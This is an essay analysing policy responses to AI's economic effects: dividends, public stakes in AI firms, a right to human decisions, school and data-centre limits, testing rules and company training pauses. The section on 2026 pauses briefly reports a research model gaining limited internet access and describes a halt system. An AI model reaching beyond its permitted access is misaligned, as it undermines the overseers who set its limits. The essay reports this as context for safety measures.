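Alaska has the closest thing to a public dividend from a new source of wealth. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the fund has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident, including children. The first payment was $1,000. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, and was back at $1,000 in 2025, when $1,000 bought less than a third of what it had in 1982.

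Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu estimated the dividend's effect on work in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states where employment had moved similarly before the payments began. The dividend did not clearly change the share of Alaskans with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Probably some people worked less, while others found jobs in the shops and restaurants where Alaskans spent the money.

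Alaska's payments of $1,000 or $2,000 a year are too small to live on, so they don't show what a full basic income would do. Eva Vivalt and colleagues tested a bigger payment in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), a study partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. People who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others. That drop would be a problem in an economy short of workers, but it would hardly matter in one where AI did most of the work.

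Alaska's politics are more worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on a dividend. In 2016, after low oil prices caused a state budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the payment. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the constitution allowed him to. Alaska has no state income tax, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for the same money every year. The government could cut the payment even though Alaskans had votes, a large fund and decades of past payments.

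### What a public claim on compute would pay

In the land economy, AI that does the work of 9,900 extra people raises output to 1,000 but cuts the wage from 0.5 to 0.05. The compute earns 9,900 × 0.05, or 495. The state could claim part of that income, through a tax or by owning shares, and divide it equally among the 100 people.

| Public share of compute's income | Payment per person | Total income of a worker without land |
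|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 |
| 9.1% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2.48 | 2.53 |

A claim on about 9% restores the old wage, and a claim on 20% gives a landless worker twice as much as before AI.

The payment also reaches people who refuse AI, but it would not make them independent. Someone who wanted to live by farming could rent about a fifth of a unit of land with the whole 0.99, at 5 a unit. Working it by hand would yield 0.44. They would give up more than half of what they could have by taking the payment and keeping an ordinary job or a tiny plot. With a dividend, people can refuse AI at work or at home much more easily than they can leave for a no-AI zone, because the dividend doesn't lower the rent.

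The table ignores several things that would happen in a real economy. For example, owners who keep only 80% of compute's income might invest less. If they built a fifth less compute, output would be about 896 and a landless worker would have 0.94 instead of 1.04. Companies could also hide profits. If they hid half of them, the worker would have about 0.55, still slightly more than before AI.

The scheme could fail if the compute is abroad, because a state can tax a data centre on its own land, even if foreigners own it, but not one in another country. If four-fifths of the income went to compute abroad, a 20% claim on the rest would leave a landless worker with about 0.25, half the old wage. Most countries are closer to this case than the United States is. The economist Anton Korinek ranks the global distribution of income among the most severe challenges. Many poorer countries would also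 struggle to pay people even if they had the money, since only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to International Labour Organization figures that Anthropic cites.

### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic's framework ties policy to the American unemployment rate, which was 4.3% when the framework came out (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has a large stake in the rules governments adopt, so the framework is best read as an interested party's proposal.

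| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, and tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically, payments to people who have used theirs up, and rules that slow job losses |
| Above past peaks | Lasting income support for much of the workforce, new taxes, and more public spending on work such as care and teaching |

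The capital accounts would build on those the government now opens for newborns, which can hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and workers whose jobs AI threatens, and eventually to everyone of working age. It also wants the accounts to be allowed to hold shares in AI companies. It concedes that they grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,400 after five years and $3,400 after 18. Anthropic also wants to let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house. That is sensible, but the people who most need to make withdrawals will have the smallest balances left to grow.

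Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If it covered half the difference, a programmer who went from $100,000 to $60,000 would get $20,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American research which found that the policy got people back to work and paid for itself through lower benefit payments and higher tax receipts, but adds that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance helps if there are other jobs to move to, but Anthropic warns that measures like this could do harm in a lasting collapse of employment, because they tie income more closely to having a job.

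Unemployment benefits are the most tested part of the plan. Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions because the existing triggers take effect late, and Anthropic suggests an automatic extension for every state. Old state computer systems had trouble handling claims during the pandemic, so updating them would be worthwhile even if AI put nobody out of work.

Anthropic is much vaguer about unprecedented unemployment. It lists basic income, wealth funds, shares for workers, and taxes on consumption, capital gains and AI use, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Gizmodo notes that the highest American unemployment on record was 25%, in 1933. If "past peaks" means that year, a country with 20% unemployment would not yet qualify for the measures that would change ownership. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on AI economics, also describes basic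 income and new tax bases as reserved for unprecedented joblessness.

Waiting is a serious weakness in Anthropic's plan if people lose bargaining power as employers stop needing them. The plan leaves the most contested measures for later, when workers may be least able to win them. It does propose starting the capital accounts immediately, on the ground that they must begin before the disruption is visible, but the same reasoning applies to a wealth fund or a tax.

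The unemployment rate could also miss the harm. Someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed, and firms can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. Anthropic names wages and labour's share of income as other signals to watch, but sets no thresholds for them.

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the framework, is blunter about the downsides. He thinks governments should readily accept some inefficiency to slow job losses, because growth from AI would probably make up for it. He suggests funding a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains. He considers giving people purpose a more important problem, but one that policy can't solve directly.

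Alongside these proposals, Amodei's company committed $350 million to research on economic policy and a fellowship programme. Five months later it raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to the Associated Press. Letting millions of government-backed accounts hold AI shares would also create new buyers for those shares. That is a reason to ask why the accounts should favour AI companies over a broadly diversified fund, though it doesn't make the idea bad.

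### Should the public own part of the AI companies?

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) centres on a wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, with every citizen holding a stake in the fund. The paper calls its ideas "early and exploratory". According to The Next Web (2026), AI companies would contribute part of the money. The Decoder reports that the plan also includes higher capital gains taxes for top earners and trials of a four-day week on full pay.

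OpenAI left open how much the companies would contribute. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points to Altman's earlier idea of a yearly tax of 2.5% of a large company's market value, payable in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay it, the fund would own about 20% of each company after nine years and 40% after 20. The richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares, Gardels notes, so this would greatly change who benefits.

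OpenAI has reportedly discussed a far smaller offer with the White House. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a donation of 1% to 5% of the company's shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and 5% of a company that size comes to about $256 for each American. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would send each of them about $13 a year.

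Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund that could never sell them, and each year Congress could spend up to 5% of their average value on dividends, housing, education and health care. Sanders estimates an initial dividend of about $1,000 a person.

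That dividend would leave nothing for housing or schools. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) puts the fund's value at about $7 trillion, and 5% of that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The money is also supposed to come from company dividends. Because the fund would own half the shares, the companies would have to pay all shareholders $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026 and that the company was losing money. Sanders accepts that many AI firms are not yet profitable. His fund might pay well one day, but it could not pay each American $1,000 soon.

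Sanders compares his fund to Alaska's and Norway's, and Cameron objects that Silicon Valley companies are nothing like the industries that usually pay for such funds. Oil stays where it is, and the state often owns it before anyone drills. An AI company depends on staff and investors who could leave, and a rival could make it worthless. The bill has rules against moving offshore, but engineers could still leave. A tax on all large companies, or a fund that holds shares in the whole market, would be less exposed to one industry's failure.

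Other critics worry about how government ownership would affect the state. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would gain major control over the firms and a reason never to let them fail. The bill bans bailouts from the fund, though a later Congress could rescue the companies with other money. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict of interest a government has when it regulates a company it partly owns. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want public shareholders as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits. That motive would explain why a company might offer the government a 5% stake.

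Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. Sanders similarly argues that his fund's voting shares would let the public "stand up and say no" to developments that could hurt people. The president would appoint the fund's seven board members and the Senate would confirm them, so which developments the public refused would depend on who had won the last elections.

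President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake. He told reporters that companies might give something back and that "the public will become very rich" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). Voters may hear the same promise from both parties, although the sums on offer range from $13 to $1,000 a year.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind's policy institute, judges economic policies by their effect on people's welfare and by how much say they give people. A monthly payment from a remote agency can improve people's welfare but give them little say. Shares that citizens own and vote themselves would give them more, but few small shareholders vote.

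### A right to a human decision

Money lets people pay for alternatives to AI, but they can't choose another provider for some decisions, such as those made by a tax office.

The best-known legal protection is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. A refused loan usually counts, but a film recommendation doesn't. Organisations can still automate such decisions when a contract with the person requires it, a law permits it, or the person explicitly agrees. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person have a human step in, give their side and contest the result.

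In practice, many people can appeal to a human after a machine has decided. The article covers less than its admirers hope. It does not apply to a chatbot that answers a company's phone, or to a scan that software reads and a doctor then properly checks. A lender might try to avoid the article by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends, but the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023. It ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws heavily on it.

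Pressure to loosen the rule is growing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wording that would let companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The same year, Britain rewrote its own version to allow most automated decisions as long as people can challenge them.

The company pays for human reviews at first and then passes the cost on to its customers. If a review costs €40 and one applicant in 50 asks for one, each applicant pays only 80 cents. But the right to a review is worth little if reviewers nearly always uphold the machine's decision.

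A 2023 opinion piece in The Journal makes a much stronger proposal, "AI-free sanctuaries", which would let people opt out of AI in areas of life they choose, such as education or health, without economic or social drawbacks. No government could promise that. If an AI system reads scans in minutes and the hospital has only two radiologists left, a patient who insists on a radiologist will have to wait. A law could reasonably forbid fees or penalties for opting out, but the patient would still wait longer.

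Amodei proposes a right to use AI, in contrast to a right to refuse it. Anyone facing action by the government, such as a prosecution, would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. This would protect people who use AI from an unfair contest, but someone who refuses it would need a human lawyer willing to use it for them.

### Keeping another way open

Some laws require organisations to give people a way to avoid machines from the start. A 2024 law in Brussels requires public bodies to keep offering help at a counter, by telephone and by post. A Spanish law passed in December 2025 stops large companies from relying only on automated answers when customers call.

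If the law makes the bank keep its £200,000 branch open and forbids a special fee for using it, all 4,000 customers pay £50 each. The 3,000 who have switched to an AI assistant and never visit the branch contribute £150,000 of the total. They may think this is fair, since people without children also pay for schools. They may be less willing to pay when only 100 customers still visit and each one costs £2,000.

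Companies can lower the cost of human service by sharing it. If five banks of the same size used one branch, each customer would pay £10. British banks already share branches in towns that have lost their own. Requiring an industry as a whole to provide some human service in each town would therefore cost much less than requiring every company to do so, and an old customer could still avoid talking to a chatbot.

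Governments can also pay people to do jobs such as teaching and care. Anthropic suggests funding these jobs with part of any surplus from AI, both to fill existing shortages in the United States and to keep paid work available. Such spending would also preserve human teachers and nurses for people who prefer them and give income to people who own no shares, so it serves both abundance and refusal better than most of the other proposals. Taxpayers bear the cost, which will rise relative to the price of whatever AI has made cheap.

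### Schools and data centres

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, restricted AI in September 2026. New York banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, Education Week reported, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

Some parents let their own child use AI but would prefer that no student used it. They could not have achieved this alone, but the districts' bans do it for them during school hours. Families can still buy a subscription for use at home, so children whose parents won't or can't pay may lose the only supervised AI practice they would have had.

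How much anyone loses from a ban on AI in schools depends on whether AI helps students learn, and the evidence is thin. Of the 1,686 papers in a Stanford review, only 52 could test cause and effect, Education Week reported in November 2026. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Given this evidence, a temporary ban is defensible because a district can lift it in a year. It would be more useful for districts to let some schools try AI tutors and compare the results.

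Limits on data centres affect more people than the residents who ask for them. Singapore paused approvals for new ones from 2019 until 2022. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, the grid operator stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. Such limits spare residents noise and pressure on the grid, but landowners lose a tenant and the company pays more to build somewhere else. Unless many places refuse at once, the company runs the same models on the same number of chips in another county or country.

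Amodei sees hostility to data centres mainly as an outlet for wider economic worries. He wants AI companies to pay for any rise in local electricity prices, which Anthropic has promised to do. That would be fair to people who object to higher bills, but it would do nothing for someone who opposes a data centre because of what its AI might do to their job.

The land economy suggests that such a person isn't irrational. If limits on building halve the amount of compute, a landless worker's wage rises from 0.05 to 0.07 when there is no dividend. With a dividend funded by a 20% public claim on compute's income, the same limits cut that worker's total income from 1.04 to 0.77. A share of the gains thus gives people who had a reason to block data centres a reason to allow them. A dividend could reduce much of the opposition to AI without changing anyone's mind about the technology, but it would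 also give the majority a financial reason to lose patience with neighbours who still refuse AI.

### Testing before release

Amodei's main safety proposal, which borrows from aviation, would require a qualified outsider to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the release. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report accidents promptly.

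The testers could be a public agency or private bodies licensed by the government. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a company get too close to its examiners. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane before two of them crashed, killing 346 people. US regulators then grounded the plane for 20 months, and passengers returned to it afterwards.

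Companies would bear most of the direct cost. A fixed testing cost is a bigger burden for a small developer than for Google, so a high threshold protects small firms as well as people who tinker with existing models. Tests in those four areas would reassure people who fear a catastrophe, but they would not address privacy, jobs or loss of skill, which are the reasons many people limit their use of AI.

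Drug approval is one area where Amodei worries about too much caution. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. If he is right about how many treatments AI will produce, cutting one year from that process would help patients more than any likely test of an AI model would harm them.

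### The pauses of 2026

Companies also slowed down without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, according to Axios. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that its most advanced training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

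On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI.

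The public probably lost very little from these pauses. Six weeks is less than 2% of the time a drug spends in the approval process. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Useful capabilities would presumably arrive about that much later too. But such a short delay also seems weak as a safety measure, unless the company uses the six weeks for work it would otherwise have skipped.

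It is less clear whether pauses build trust. A company that stops when something goes wrong gives people some reason to believe it would stop again. But the company chooses when to resume, and outsiders can't check whether the repair worked. Most Americans don't trust businesses to use AI responsibly, so a company's own account of its caution will persuade only some of them. News of a pause could also frighten people who hadn't known anything was wrong. The 737 MAX became acceptable again after regulators in several countries examined it, which suggests that a pause builds more public trust when someone outside the company decides it can end.

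Competition limits what one company can do. In June, Anthropic argued that governments should apply any rules on the pace of job losses to every firm, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's own delay. A company can manage a six-week delay on its own, but a year would probably require a law that binds its rivals, and for the most advanced models that law would have to apply in other countries too.

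### What becomes harder to pass later

Some measures get harder to pass as the industry grows. When Sanders published his bill, a tax taking half of Anthropic's shares would have fallen on founders, staff and private investors. Since the share sale in November, pension funds and small savers can also own shares, and they would have reason to oppose the tax. Delay also weakens a fund that takes 2.5% a year. If it starts in 2036, it won't reach 20% until 2045, when workers may have little bargaining power left.

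A testing rule that can block a model's release has no effect on models that people have already downloaded, so each year of delay leaves more systems beyond the rule's reach. Amodei thinks that visible dangers and a public backlash have made politicians unusually willing to act now.

Other measures may become easier to pass once many people have lost work. The United States set up Social Security and national unemployment insurance in 1935, after the worst of the Depression, when voters had seen how quickly anyone could lose a job. If unemployment reached 10% again, Congress would probably extend benefits as it has before. It is therefore less risky for Anthropic to leave extended benefits for later than to leave new taxes and wealth funds, because a frightened majority is enough to pass emergency benefits, while a lasting claim on AI's income would have to overcome opposition from AI's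 owners.

School restrictions can wait or change from year to year with little harm, but some human alternatives can't wait because they take too long to rebuild. A bank that has closed its branches could reopen a shared counter within months if a law required it. A hospital that has stopped training radiologists would need more than a decade to replace them. A legislature that wants patients to be able to choose a human radiologist in 2040 therefore has to pay for training places well before then, even when the AI system already looks good enough.
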